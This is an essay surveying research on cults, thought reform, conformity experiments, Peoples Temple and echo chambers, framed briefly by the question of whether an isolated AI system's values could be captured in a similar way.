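# Cults and closed information environments: how they replace a person's values, and whether an isolated AGI could go the same way

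## High-control groups and the capture of values

A high-control group, religious or not, regulates its members' contacts, information, time and decisions far more than ordinary associations do. Some new religions, political sects and communes fit this description. The everyday word is "cult", but using it has come to signal a side in a long academic dispute. Kent and Lindquist (2020), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, note that critics of these groups tend to write "cult", while scholars who think better of them write "new religious movement". The term "high-control" is neutral on doctrine and refers to things an observer can check, such as whom members may see, what they may read and how much of the day is their own.

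High-control groups usually create a closed information environment, a setting in which almost everything a person hears comes from sources that share one set of views or answer to one party. A prison cell or an online forum that dissenters have left can also be such an environment. These settings lack outside correction, meaning disagreement, evidence or consequences that come from beyond the setting and do not depend on the beliefs held there. A failed harvest, for example, is outside correction for a commune's theory of farming, even if nobody there sees a newspaper.

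Value capture, in the broad sense that suits these groups, happens when the values of a person's group or environment replace the ones they held before. The term comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who uses it more narrowly. His *Value Capture* (2024) sets three conditions: a person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming; an institution or other setting offers an explicit version of them, usually simplified and often numerical; and that version, unaltered, comes to dominate the person's reasoning in that part of life. In a podcast interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he puts it more briefly: "the simplified version takes over". In one of his examples, two friends on holiday skip the opera because it would add too few steps to their fitness trackers. In another, law school applicants stop asking what kind of lawyer they want to be and aim for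 the school highest in a magazine's ranking.

The broader sense of capture is useful because a religious or political doctrine need not be simpler than the values it displaces. Two of Nguyen's points still apply. He counts both willing and forced adoption as capture, so a member's consent does not settle whether capture has happened. He also describes "application capture", in which people still profess their old values but use an outside standard to judge what counts as living up to them. His example is a scholar who still speaks of truth and wisdom but judges each article by its citations. Similarly, a member of a high-control group could still value honesty but let the leaders decide which statements are honest, and a questionnaire that asked her to name her values would not detect the change.

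### Behaviour, belief and value

A group can change what its members do, what they believe, and what they value for its own sake. Outsiders see only the behaviour and have to infer the beliefs and values, often wrongly.

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, describes an elderly Belgian bishop who spent three years in a Chinese prison in the early 1950s, where cellmates and jailers pressed him to denounce himself as an imperialist. When they spoke of the state, the people and imperialist greed, the bishop mentally substituted God, his own Christians and sinful self-love. He could then sincerely admit to shortcomings, since he believed he had many before God. He eventually agreed to a somewhat exaggerated confession, and he left prison feeling that his religious life had deepened. Although his conduct had changed a great deal,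 his values had changed very little. Lifton suspected that the resistance was less complete than it looked, because the bishop said, half joking, that he had been "almost converted" in the early weeks.

Lifton describes a Canadian teacher, whom he calls Jane Darrow, whose sense of good and bad changed more than her beliefs about what she had done. After more than four years in prison, she praised her captors to reporters and said they had been right to arrest her. Yet she had never managed to fully believe she had committed the espionage she confessed to. She dealt with the discrepancy by treating her own case as unimportant beside the achievements of the new society. Back in Canada, she felt guilty towards the prison officials whenever she had a critical thought about them.

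### Thought reform

The journalist Edward Hunter brought the word "brainwashing" into English around 1950, translating the Chinese colloquialism *hsi nao*, "wash brain". The Chinese Communists had an official term, which Lifton translates as "thought reform". They ran the programme in universities, offices and prisons, chiefly on their own population. It combined confession, in which people exposed and renounced their past, with re-education, which was meant to remake them as Communists.

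Lifton had served in Korea and Japan as an Air Force psychiatrist and examined American prisoners of war on their release. He stopped in Hong Kong on his way home in January 1954 and stayed 17 months. There he interviewed 25 Westerners who had come out of Chinese prisons, 13 of them missionaries, and 15 Chinese intellectuals, most of them through an interpreter. He averaged 15 to 20 hours with each Westerner, often starting within days of their release.

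The prisoners' confessions tended to follow one course. A man began by trying to give an accurate account, which his interrogators rejected. He then produced a wild confession full of invented crimes. Under further pressure he returned to real events, now retold as offences, and he finished with a short formal statement. A priest whom Lifton calls Father Luca accused himself at great length, but his final confession was two paragraphs containing the same two charges the officials had picked for him at the start. Lifton's explanation is that the officials wanted Luca to accuse himself and mean it. Every prisoner had at some point failed by his own standards, and the reformers exploited his guilt by explaining those real failings in the terms of Communist doctrine. Luca was vulnerable partly because he was conscientious. A group can therefore use a person's existing values to help replace those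 values.

Of the 25 Westerners, Lifton classed fifteen as obviously confused about what they now believed, eight as apparent resisters and two as apparent converts. He used the word "apparent" deliberately. Even the deepest change he saw modified the earlier self without replacing all of it. The Chinese sample was clearly skewed, because most of those subjects had left the mainland, often after reacting badly to thought reform, and people who had embraced it had less reason to be in Hong Kong. Lifton also had no interviews from before the arrests, so he reconstructed each person's earlier values from memories, mostly the person's own.

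From this material Lifton drew eight themes, which he offered as criteria for judging any environment:

- *Milieu control*: command over communication, including what people say to themselves.
- *Mystical manipulation*: staged experiences that seem spontaneous and appear to serve a higher purpose.
- *The demand for purity*: a division of the world into pure and impure, with constant guilt for falling short.
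- *The cult of confession*: compulsory and repeated self-exposure.
- *The "sacred science"*: a doctrine that nobody may question and that claims scientific exactness.
- *Loading the language*: stock phrases that bring thought to a halt.
- *Doctrine over person*: the precedence of doctrine over a member's own experience and memory.
- *The dispensing of existence*: a line between people who have a right to exist and people who do not.

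Lifton meant the items on his list as matters of degree. He warned that no setting ever achieves complete totalism, his word for all-or-nothing systems of belief, and that many moderate settings show some signs of it. The list therefore helps in comparing environments, but it sets no threshold and does not measure how those environments affect people. Readers turned it into a checklist anyway. In a 1989 preface, Lifton recalled hearing that people trying to talk members out of cults were using the chapter, and then that cult leaders were studying it too, supposedly to show that their groups did not match. In the same preface, he defined a cult as a group that has a charismatic leader who increasingly becomes the object of worship, practises something like thought reform, and exploits its recruits from above.

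The social psychologist Edgar Schein studied the same events to learn how a conviction first weakens. For *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961) interviewed fifteen people and adapted a model from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. In this model, a belief or value stays stable because many forces hold it in balance, including friends' expectations, past successes, the wish to remain consistent and the fear of looking weak. Anyone who wants to change it can add pressure on one side or remove support on the other. The change then happens in three stages.

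*Unfreezing* upsets the balance until the person feels a need to change. In the prisons, this came from lost sleep, humiliation by cellmates, informers who made trust impossible, and mail that never came or brought only bad news. *Changing* gives that need a direction, through arguments, new information or someone to imitate, and the person may experience it as seeing the light. *Refreezing* fits the new view into the rest of the personality and into relationships with people whose opinion matters. Persuaders often cannot control this last stage, because those people may be elsewhere. When Jane Darrow returned, for example, one close friend in Canada listened for hours and gently pointed out Communist inconsistencies, while another, himself a former prisoner, had kept his new loyalties. Lifton found that her feelings about her reform depended largely on which friend she was talking to.

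Three stages like these are easy to find in hindsight in almost any change of mind, and Schein and colleagues asked readers to treat most of their assertions as hypotheses. They also chose their fifteen interviewees for having been subjected to the full force of the programme, so the sample cannot show how often it worked. Schein's earlier work with American soldiers captured in Korea is more informative on that question. The Chinese skilfully broke up the prisoners' social ties and obtained a good deal of collaboration, but in most cases the collaboration involved no ideological change.

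### The brainwashing dispute

In the 1970s people began applying the idea, previously used for Chinese prisons, to new religions in the West. The best-known case was the Unification Church of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, whose followers the newspapers called Moonies. Many recruits were young, middle-class and well educated, and their parents could not understand why they had given up careers to sell flowers in the street. Some clinicians attributed it to social and psychological pressure. Margaret Singer, an American psychologist who had interviewed nearly 300 current and former members of various groups, argued that such pressure could narrow attention and weaken reasoning enough to hold people without physical force. In the strongest versions of this explanation, the group rather than the recruit made the decision to join.

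Organisations of parents and former members did more than the clinicians to spread those strong versions. Many of the clinicians avoided the word "brainwashing" and accepted that some people join after an informed decision. The main organisation in England was FAIR (Family, Action, Information, Rescue), founded in 1976. Eileen Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, recalls that FAIR was likely to tell families they would not see their relative again without drastic measures. Some of its core members took part in "deprogramming", which meant seizing adult converts and holding them until they gave up the group.

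A member of the Unification Church had asked Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, whether she would study it. She spent about two years securing her terms, which included independent funding and a complete membership list from which to draw a random sample. She used questionnaires, interviews lasting eight hours or more, and stays in the church's centres. She concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible", since most people who went to its workshops never joined and most who joined soon left. She doubted both that converts had no choice and that they chose with complete freedom, as the members insisted, and wanted to know what mixture of personal characteristics and surroundings led someone to join.

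The American sociologist James Richardson argued that the brainwashing theory treated recruits as passive, when many of them had gone looking for a group in order to change their lives. He also argued that the theory was convenient because it let parents blame the group, let former members disown a decision they regretted, gave deprogrammers a profession and a legal defence, and gave rival churches a way to attack the group. He objected to the use of Lifton and Schein, who had studied people in captivity and had found more compliance than conversion. He also doubted the testimony of deprogrammed members, because successful deprogramming consisted largely of teaching them that they had been brainwashed.

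The point about testimony is strong. The point about convenience is weaker, since a theory can suit its supporters and still be true, and its opponents had interests too. Kent and Lindquist describe scholars on both sides who appeared as expert witnesses, and new religions that sponsored academic work or took on scholars as consultants. They also find a central confusion in the argument, because some writers used "brainwashing" to mean a psychological condition, the loss of an independent mind, while others meant a social programme of harsh punishment, forced confession, isolation and intense study. A group could run the programme without producing the condition. Barker's results are strong evidence that the condition is not reliably produced in recruits, but they do not show what happens over years to the few who stay.

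The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended a narrower claim about brainwashing. In *The Blacklisting of a Concept* (1997), he complained that the word had become too emotionally charged for scholars to discuss its usefulness calmly. In a passage that the article *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith* reproduces, he defended brainwashing as "a precise and empirically testable conjecture", but did not say that anyone had proved it to be the best explanation of commitment to new religions. He was more interested in why some members find it so hard to leave than in how people join, and he treated brainwashing as one of several sources of exit costs, the losses a member would face on leaving. Zablocki (2005) insisted that the process did not turn people into robots, though they might look like robots for a short time while they were short of sleep and under random interrogation.

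David Bromley, another sociologist, called Zablocki's concept of brainwashing vague and ultimately untestable. The psychologist Dick Anthony asked what would distinguish brainwashing from any other intense religious conversion, and how anyone could measure the feeling of being trapped. Zablocki replied by dividing Anthony's critique into 98 propositions and judged that none of them was a relevant and correct objection to his theory. He was judging criticism of his own work, so this probably did not settle the matter, and Anthony's question about measurement was fair.

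Much of the dispute is over whether members share a group's values because people who already held them joined and stayed, or because the group changed them. People who claim that groups override members' will need evidence of what members valued before they joined, preferably from records or witnesses from that time. They also need a comparison with similar people who encountered the group but didn't join, and a test of "overriding" that wouldn't apply equally to a monastery or an army training camp. Barker and Richardson need different evidence. Refusals and departures show that a group has little power over most of the people it approaches, but not that long-term members arrived with their present values or adopted them through ordinary persuasion. To support his brainwashing conjecture, Zablocki would need a way to identify brainwashing independently of its result. He would then have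 to show that people who have undergone it find leaving harder than members of comparable groups who stand to lose just as much in family, housing and work.

Artificial intelligence researchers study this subject because a machine might also do most of its reasoning without outside correction. This could happen with brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns continually by reinforcement, as many researchers think the human brain does, with a reward function that serves as its innate drives. It could also happen with language-model agents, which already exist. These systems give a text-predicting model tools and tasks, and often run as many copies at once.

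## Isolation from people who would object

In Schein's model, friends' expectations help hold a person's beliefs in place. A group can weaken this influence without discussing the beliefs, by changing whom a recruit spends time with. Usually the recruit first makes friends inside the group and sees less of his old ones. Later he moves in with members, speaks to outsiders only when a member is present, and finally breaks with his family.

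Chris Edwards, a former Moonie, describes such a sequence in his memoir *Crazy for God*, which The New York Review of Books reviewed. In the summer of 1975 he had just graduated from Yale, and his girlfriend had left him. A man his age approached him in the street in Berkeley and invited him to dinner with a "family". That night the family drove him to its farm at Boonville, north of San Francisco, for the weekend. He agreed to stay another week, and then three more. Members accompanied him everywhere, even to the bathroom, and when he phoned home one of them listened in. Nobody had told him that the farm belonged to the Unification Church. About six weeks after the dinner he was a full-time member selling flowers in the street, and he had renounced his parents in favour of Moon and Moon's wife, the "True Parents".

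Edwards left after seven months, when his parents had a deprogrammer seize him, so Richardson's doubts about deprogrammed witnesses apply to him. Barker's findings suggest that he was also unusual in joining. His memoir is better evidence of what order the steps can come in than of how often they work.

Relationships outside the group expose a member to disagreement, remind him who he is apart from the group, and give him somewhere to go if he leaves. A sister who calls every Sunday can tell him she thinks the leader is a fraud. Even if she never does, she talks to him as her brother and as the boy who used to play the trumpet, so he keeps a sense of himself that doesn't involve the group. She also has a spare bed he could use if he left. If the calls stop, he loses the disagreement and the second identity, leaving becomes harder, and the only people whose approval he still wants are members.

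Some recruits have few ties outside the group to begin with. In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied an early American group of Moon's followers, which they gave a different name. They concluded that people converted when they had formed close bonds with members and had weak bonds, or none, with outsiders who might object. So if long-term members know hardly anyone outside the group, the group did not necessarily cut them off.

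### The effect of one dissenter

The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on how people respond when everyone around them disagrees. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male students who had to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. People working without group pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time. All but one of the students in each group were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student heard most of their answers before giving his own.

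Asch tested 123 students in this position. They gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of the trials on which the majority was wrong. About a quarter of the students never went along with the majority, while a few did so nearly every time. The error rate rose from 3.6% against one opponent to 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, then stayed between about 31% and 37% as Asch added more, up to fifteen.

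When a single other person in the room gave correct answers, the students made only a quarter as many errors. Errors still fell to 9% in a version where the dissenter always chose a line that was further off than the majority's. Vernon Allen and John Levine (1971), in *Social Support and Conformity*, later found that even a partner with obviously poor eyesight reduced conformity, though by less than a partner who could see well. An outside friend who doesn't share the group's doctrine may therefore help a member resist it, even if the friend understands it poorly.

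Asch also tried taking the ally away. In one series the partner answered correctly for six trials, during which 18 of the 27 students were completely independent. When he then joined the majority, the students began to conform about as often as those who had never had a partner. Errors rose less if he instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. By analogy, a recruit might lose more independence when his closest friend joins the group than when that friend moves away. The students liked the partner and said he gave them confidence, but they denied that he was the reason for their independence.

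Asch's results concern what students said in public, among strangers, about the length of a line. In interviews afterwards, some of those who yielded said they had decided that the group was right and they were wrong, while others said they had gone along so as not to spoil the results. So only some of them had changed their beliefs, and Asch did not study values.

The basic finding has held up. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports a replication at the University of Bern with 210 participants, most of them women, and five confederates in each group. Participants gave the wrong answer 33% of the time when the confederates did. The rate was 25% among a second set of participants, who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. A meta-analysis the paper cites, covering 44 close replications, also gives an average of 25%, so Asch's own figure was somewhat high.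 The Bern experiment did not include a dissenting partner, and the evidence for that effect is still mostly decades old.

Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions. The confederates all answered "yes" in some groups and "no" in others. When they said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when they said the opposite. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader call this strikingly close to the result for lines, but the two figures are not comparable, because the gap combines the pull towards "yes" in one group with the pull towards "no" in the other. The questions were also mild, and many participants had probably never thought about them. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, used a live local issue. Franzen and Mader report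 that 38% of those who discussed it with a group for 30 to 45 minutes changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information contradicting their view. That study had 58 participants, and a discussion exposes people to arguments as well as pressure.

### Bennington College

A laboratory session is too short to show whether people come to hold the views they voice. The social psychologist Theodore Newcomb watched students over several years after he joined the faculty of Bennington College in 1934. Bennington was a new and very small women's college in the Vermont hills. Most of the students came from wealthy, conservative families, but hardly any of their teachers were conservative. Newcomb's *Personality and Social Change* (1943) reports that 62% of first-year students supported Alf Landon, the Republican candidate in the 1936 presidential election, compared with 43% of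 second-year students and 15% of those in their third and fourth years.

That comparison is between different women at one moment, so it could mislead if conservative students tended to drop out. But Newcomb also followed the same women through college, and he judged that departures did not explain the result. In *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, a memoir of his colleague, Converse notes that students moved further towards liberal views with each year of study. The shift was greatest among the students most involved in college life and most respected by the others. The respect could have been a cause or an effect of the shift, since a community with liberal views may admire people who adopt them.

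Nobody forced the Bennington students to change. They could read any newspaper, and they went home for the holidays. Hyman (1960) recalls that Newcomb explained the change by how each woman related to the college, particularly whether it had become her reference group, a group whose standards she used to judge herself. Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb (1991), in *Political Attitudes over the Lifespan*, describe a close-knit community in which progressive ideas spread well beyond the social science courses. The less conservative students were more likely to be leaders, and the women tended to count liberal classmates among their closer friends. A student who wanted friends and standing at the college would mostly have had to find them among people who disagreed with her parents.

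Bennington shows that a new social circle can change people's political convictions without force or deception, even when their old ties survive. The college was hardly a closed information environment, though. Many of the students had led sheltered lives, and in the middle of the Depression they probably learned more about the rest of the country there than they had from their families.

The change also lasted. When Newcomb studied the women again around 1960, he found their views impressively stable, and Converse adds that this was as true of those who had changed at college as of those who had arrived liberal. *Persistence and Change* (Newcomb, Koenig, Flacks and Warwick, 1967) attributes much of this stability to the people around the women after college. Graduates whose husbands and friends shared their liberal views tended to keep them, while those who had married into conservative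 circles were more likely to return to conservative views. According to the grant database Grantome, researchers planned a third round in the 1980s and hoped to reach about 400 of the women by telephone.

The effect of surroundings is hard to separate from that of choice here, because a liberal graduate could pick a liberal husband. The political psychologist David Sears (1990) raised a related difficulty, that an attitude may last because it is strong or because nobody has challenged it. *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (McAdam, 1989) has a better comparison group. McAdam traced 330 applicants to the 1964 Freedom Summer civil rights project, of whom 212 had gone and 118 had withdrawn. Judging by their application forms, the two groups had been much alike beforehand. Afterwards, the volunteers were more politically active than those who had withdrawn, and the most active were those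 who stayed in touch with other volunteers.

Most colleges do not have Bennington's effect. *Neither influence nor selection* (2020) followed two groups of students at the University of Notre Dame, whose average political position stayed fairly constant. *Gender differential effect of college on political orientation* (2023) describes mixed research on whether college itself makes students more liberal. Its co-author Stephen Vaisey, a sociologist, told Higher Ed Dive that if college was ever dramatically liberalising, "it was in the past and it was especially for women". Living among other students is evidently not enough to produce the effect. Bennington's teachers also held nearly uniform views, its student body was small enough for everyone to know who was admired, and a national crisis made the teachers' views persuasive.

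### Peoples Temple

Over more than a decade, the Peoples Temple cut far more ties than Bennington did. Jim Jones founded it in Indianapolis in the 1950s as a racially integrated church, which was rare at the time. Rebecca Moore, a scholar of religion whose two sisters died with the group, traces its history in *Understanding Jonestown and Peoples Temple* (2009).

In 1965 Jones, who had warned of a coming nuclear war, took well over a hundred followers from Indiana to Redwood Valley in rural northern California. They left behind relatives, neighbours and jobs, but they could still learn nearly anything because they worked for local employers, sent their children to public schools and read the same newspapers as everyone else.

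In the early 1970s the Temple expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles. Many members moved into communal houses and handed over their wages or property, and some let other members raise their children. Meetings and bus trips filled their evenings and weekends, leaving little time for outside friends. Their housemates, and often their families, were likely to be members too. But they still lived in large cities, with television, newspapers and colleagues who were not members. Some members left, including eight young people who went together in 1973.

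A small party of Temple members began clearing land for Jonestown in the jungle of north-western Guyana in 1974. For the next three years most members stayed in California and knew the settlement mainly from the Temple's own films and reports. In the summer of 1977, the magazine *New West* prepared an article in which former members described beatings and financial abuse. Hundreds of members left for Guyana within a few months, some without saying goodbye to their relatives. Deborah Layton, who escaped in May 1978, said in an affidavit the next month that Jones had told black members they would end up in concentration camps if they stayed in the United States.

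The move cut residents off from colleagues, neighbours and chance conversations with strangers. The capital, Georgetown, was about 150 miles away, and no road led there. In April 1978 Concerned Relatives, a group of families and former members, accused Jones of forbidding telephone calls, censoring incoming and outgoing letters, holding passports and money, and posting guards. The Temple denied that it was keeping anyone there. Residents had some contact with the outside by letter and short-wave radio, but most of their news came from Jones, who according to Layton spoke over the loudspeakers for an average of six hours a day. American consular officers visited several times and spoke to some residents apart from the others, and none of those residents asked to leave.

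On 17 November 1978 Congressman Leo Ryan arrived at Jonestown with reporters and several relatives of members. That evening a resident slipped a reporter a note asking for help to leave. By the next afternoon about fifteen people had asked to go with Ryan, and another eleven had already walked away through the jungle. Each request may have made the next one easier, as in Asch's partner effect. But some of the fifteen may have wanted to leave for months and only had the means once Ryan brought aeroplanes and witnesses.

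Temple gunmen killed Ryan and four others at the airstrip. In Jonestown 909 people died that day, most of them from cyanide, and about a third were children. A tape the FBI recovered and catalogued as Q 042 records part of the final meeting. A member named Christine Miller objected, asked whether they could still go to the Soviet Union, and argued that the children deserved to live. Nobody on the tape supported her. Jones answered her at some length, and then other members shouted her down, one of them telling her that she owed Jones her life.

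In Asch's laboratory, one dissenter was often enough to keep students from going along with a wrong majority, but he did not face armed guards, as dissenters at Jonestown did, and the students lost nothing by agreeing with him. The deaths at Jonestown don't show what isolation does to values, because the children did not choose, some adults may have had poison forced on them, and no one can now find out what the rest believed. The Temple's earlier record is more informative. Members with doubts could leave and stay with someone when the Temple was in California, but in Guyana they needed a passport, money and transport, all of which the Temple controlled.

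### Isolation without capture

Many institutions isolate people without producing anything like Jonestown. In *Asylums* (1961), the sociologist Erving Goffman classed monasteries, ships, boarding schools, barracks, prisons and mental hospitals as "total institutions", places where people live, work and sleep under one authority, apart from wider society. He found that some inmates withdrew, some defied the staff, some made themselves comfortable, and some took on the official view of themselves. Many mixed these approaches to stay out of trouble. Isolated people can therefore keep a good deal of private disbelief, particularly where they can share it with one another.

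A merchant ship isolates its crew for months, but its owners want the cargo delivered and have little interest in what the sailors believe. The crew have contracts, wages and a date for going home. Pupils at an ordinary boarding school have holidays, and parents who can take them away. In both cases isolation weakens people's ties to outsiders without ending them, and people expect to answer to those outsiders again.

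Monasteries are a harder comparison, because they do intend to shape what their members value. The sixth-century Rule of Saint Benedict forbids monks to exchange letters without the abbot's permission. But it also makes entry difficult. A newcomer has to wait at the door for several days, then hears the whole Rule read aloud three times over a year, with a reminder that he is free to go. Edwards, by contrast, spent weeks at Boonville before he learned whose farm it was. Benedict also advises the abbot to consider reasonable criticism from a visiting monk, since God may have sent him for that purpose. A man who takes vows under these conditions has mostly chosen the monastery's values beforehand, so monastic life strengthens his values more than it replaces them. Not every monastery has kept to the Rule, and an abbot who ignored these provisions would have much of the control that Jones had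 over his followers.

Some boarding schools set out to replace their pupils' values. From 1879 the Carlisle Indian Industrial School in Pennsylvania took Native American children far from their families, cut their hair, and punished them for speaking their own languages. Many similar schools followed in the United States and Canada. The schools did lasting damage to Indigenous languages and family life, though some pupils kept speaking their languages in secret. Like an ordinary boarding school, Carlisle had dormitories and timetables and kept children far from home. But its staff wanted to replace what the children had learned at home, and the children could not leave and rarely visited their families.

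Isolation seems to have the most effect when the people in charge want to change what members value and when members have no set date of return. It also matters whether members can learn of one another's doubts. Prisoners and sailors can grumble together, which gives each of them something like the partner in Asch's experiments. In the Chinese prisons that Schein studied, however, informers made this dangerous, and an inmate could be surrounded by people who privately agreed with him and never find out.

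## Control of information and the discrediting of outsiders

At Jonestown, Jones could control most of what residents heard. He could not do this in San Francisco, where members passed news-stands on their way to work. A group that can't control what its members hear or read can still teach them to disbelieve outsiders, so that a critical article doesn't persuade them even if they read it.

Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers. An epistemic bubble is a network of sources that leaves out relevant voices, whether through accident, taste or censorship. An echo chamber is a community whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, and membership requires beliefs that justify this difference in trust. Nguyen imagines someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics. He would hear about every new opera but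 might not notice his country sliding into fascism. If he met a political reporter, he would probably listen, because nobody has told him that political reporters are liars. A member of an echo chamber already has an explanation for why the reporter would lie.

Nguyen's main example comes from the communication scholars Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, who studied the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh attacked the mainstream press as a whole, attributed opposing views to bad character, and gave his listeners a vocabulary of their own. Jamieson and Cappella found that his listeners could keep their beliefs despite frequently encountering contrary opinions. Nguyen thinks this case closely resembles the traditional account of cult indoctrination, though he notes that sociologists dispute that account and does not rely on it.

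Researchers who tracked visits to news sites found that most people see outlets from across the political spectrum, and some concluded that fears about echo chambers are overblown. Nguyen replies that these data are evidence only against bubbles, since people in an echo chamber may read the other side's newspapers every day. He is right, so researchers looking for echo chambers would have to measure whom people trust and why, instead of counting visits.

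### Evidential preemption

Suppose a member is 90% sure that her leader is honest, and she hears an accusation that he has been stealing from the group. She thinks a dishonest leader would have a 50% chance of being accused of this, and an honest leader a 10% chance, since honest people have enemies too. Out of 1,000 leaders like hers, 900 would be honest, and 90 of those would be accused. Of the 100 dishonest leaders, 50 would be accused. So 90 of the 140 accused leaders would be honest, and her confidence should fall to 90/140, or about 64%.

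Now suppose the group has taught her that the world hates honest leaders and accuses them at the same rate as dishonest ones. In that case, 450 of the 900 honest leaders would face an accusation, along with the same 50 dishonest ones. Her confidence should then be 450/500, or 90%, which is where it started, even though she has taken the accusation into account.

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the leader is honest after an accusation equal the earlier odds multiplied by the chance of an accusation if he is honest, divided by the chance if he is dishonest. The odds fall to 1.8 to 1 in the first case (9 × 0.1/0.5) and stay at 9 to 1 in the second (9 × 0.5/0.5). The table below gives her confidence after up to three accusations, assuming that the accusers are independent and that a dishonest leader has a 50% chance of facing each accusation.

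| Her belief about an honest leader's chance of facing each accusation | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 26% | 7% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 94% | 96% | 97% |

In the last row, each accusation makes her more confident. Nguyen's example is a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group, and that they will call it a cult because they hate it for knowing the truth. Whenever an outsider does call it a cult, the followers see a prediction come true. Nguyen writes that every plausible real echo chamber he has come across has some belief of this kind. But if honest leaders attract more accusations than dishonest ones, a leader whom nobody accuses is more likely to be a fraud. With the figures in the last row, her confidence should drop to 78% if no accusation comes. If she counts both the accusations and their absence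 in the leader's favour, she is no longer reasoning from her own premise.

The philosopher Endre Begby uses the term "evidential preemption" for the general tactic of making a claim while warning that other people will deny it. *Evidential Preemption* (Begby, 2021) starts from the premise that anyone who reasonably takes a speaker's word may also assume that the speaker has looked at a large and fair sample of the evidence. In a chapter of his book, also called *Evidential Preemption*, Begby argues that if it is rational to accept the speaker's claim, it is rational to accept the warning too, so the hearer has already allowed for the critics' disagreement by the time she encounters it.

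A member can reason well and still end up badly wrong. Nguyen describes a teenager whose parents and teachers all belong to an echo chamber. She looks for new sources, checks them against what she knows, and rejects those that fail. These habits would serve her well almost anywhere else. Nguyen also points out that distrusting nearly everyone is sometimes right, as it would have been for an opponent of the Nazis during their rise in Germany.

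Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, agrees that people often use the tactic but disputes Begby's conclusion that it changes how a hearer ought to treat the critics. One difficulty with that conclusion seems to follow from the numbers above. If the leader says only that accusations are coming, and the member believes him, she has in effect received the accusation early. Her confidence should drop to 64% when he warns her and stay there when the critics appear. To keep it at 90%, he also has to convince her that honest leaders attract as many accusations as dishonest ones.

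She has reason to doubt that premise, because she learned it from the leader, and a dishonest leader would have taught her the same thing. If she gives it only an even chance of being true, an honest leader's chance of being accused averages 30%, and one accusation lowers her confidence to 84%. She can also check the premise against her own experience, by asking how many of the teachers, ministers and employers she considers honest have ever been accused of theft. And a premise about accusations in general may not cover a particular one. Honest leaders may often be accused of running a cult, but bank statements should seldom show the group's money in their own accounts.

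The leader deserves little credit for predicting the accusations. Nguyen says that followers who see such a prediction come true have some reason to trust the leader more. But a guilty man can predict accusations at least as easily as an innocent one, because he knows what others could find out about him.

An accusation from a loyal member is harder to dismiss because the warning was about outsiders. Believers may decide that the accuser was an outsider all along. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory that a Washington pizza restaurant was holding child slaves for leading Democrats. Edgar Welch, who belonged to an online forum devoted to the theory, went into the restaurant with a rifle to investigate. He found no children and surrendered to the police. Other members of the forum concluded that he was a paid actor. If believers treat anyone who disagrees as an enemy, no witness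 can change their minds.

Nguyen argues that more facts will not help people in this position unless they first come to trust someone outside. He cites Derek Black, whose father was a prominent white nationalist. As a teenager, Black had a following on the movement's radio. Most students at his college shunned him, but a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, invited him to Friday night dinners and slowly won his trust. Black eventually renounced the movement. This is only one case, and Black was living among outsiders at the time.

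### Loaded language and confession

Doubts can also come from a member's own experience. She may notice that the leader eats better than everyone else, or that a prophecy has failed. A warning against outsiders does not cover these doubts, but two items on Lifton's list, loaded language and confession, help a group deal with them.

Lifton quotes the stock phrase "bourgeois mentality", which the Chinese reformers used for a person's wish to express himself, his interest in other ideas, and his attempts at balanced political judgment. Someone who caught himself thinking that the other side had a point could therefore put the thought down to his class background. The reformers also told people that their doubts were personal "thought problems" left over from earlier influences. This is preemption applied to a person's own doubts. If a bourgeois upbringing would produce the same doubts whether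 or not the Party was right, then having them is not evidence that the Party was wrong.

Confession reveals a member's doubts to the authorities before they can develop. In Lifton's account, the organisation claimed to own everything in a person's mind, so keeping a memory or an idea private became immoral. A member who expects to report his doubts will start to watch for them, and he may feel guilty and afraid when an opposing idea attracts him. Confession also rewards him by relieving his guilt, making him feel close to the others who confess, and, if he accuses himself eagerly, giving him the right to judge everyone else.

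Lifton found that none of this worked completely. People made to confess repeatedly began to perform, and some admitted small things to hide larger ones. They also acquired new secrets, many of them doubts about the movement or resentment of it. Some people shouted the slogans louder to cover their unease, while others used them in public and looked for different words in private. A subject he calls Hu said that after using the same pattern of words for so long "you feel chained". That remark counts against Lifton's stronger claim that loaded language immensely narrows a person's capacity to think and feel, because Hu could see what the words were doing to him. Lifton relied on interviews, which show how the pressure felt to people but not how much of the change in their beliefs came from the vocabulary.

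### An experiment with uncensored internet

The best evidence on filtering comes from China's nationwide internet censorship. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) describe an experiment that gave some students in Beijing a way around it. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates from two universities, the majority from one of the most selective in the country. They set aside 331 who already used software to reach blocked sites, then randomly assigned about two-thirds of the other 1,476 to receive a free 18-month subscription to a fast and reliable circumvention tool.

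Chen and Yang also encouraged about two-thirds of these students to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters describing blocked news sites. For the next two months they ran four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer. Students could find the answers in minutes on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Some students without the tool received the same newsletters and quizzes, although they could not open the sites. Their views changed very little, so the encouragement had little effect by itself.

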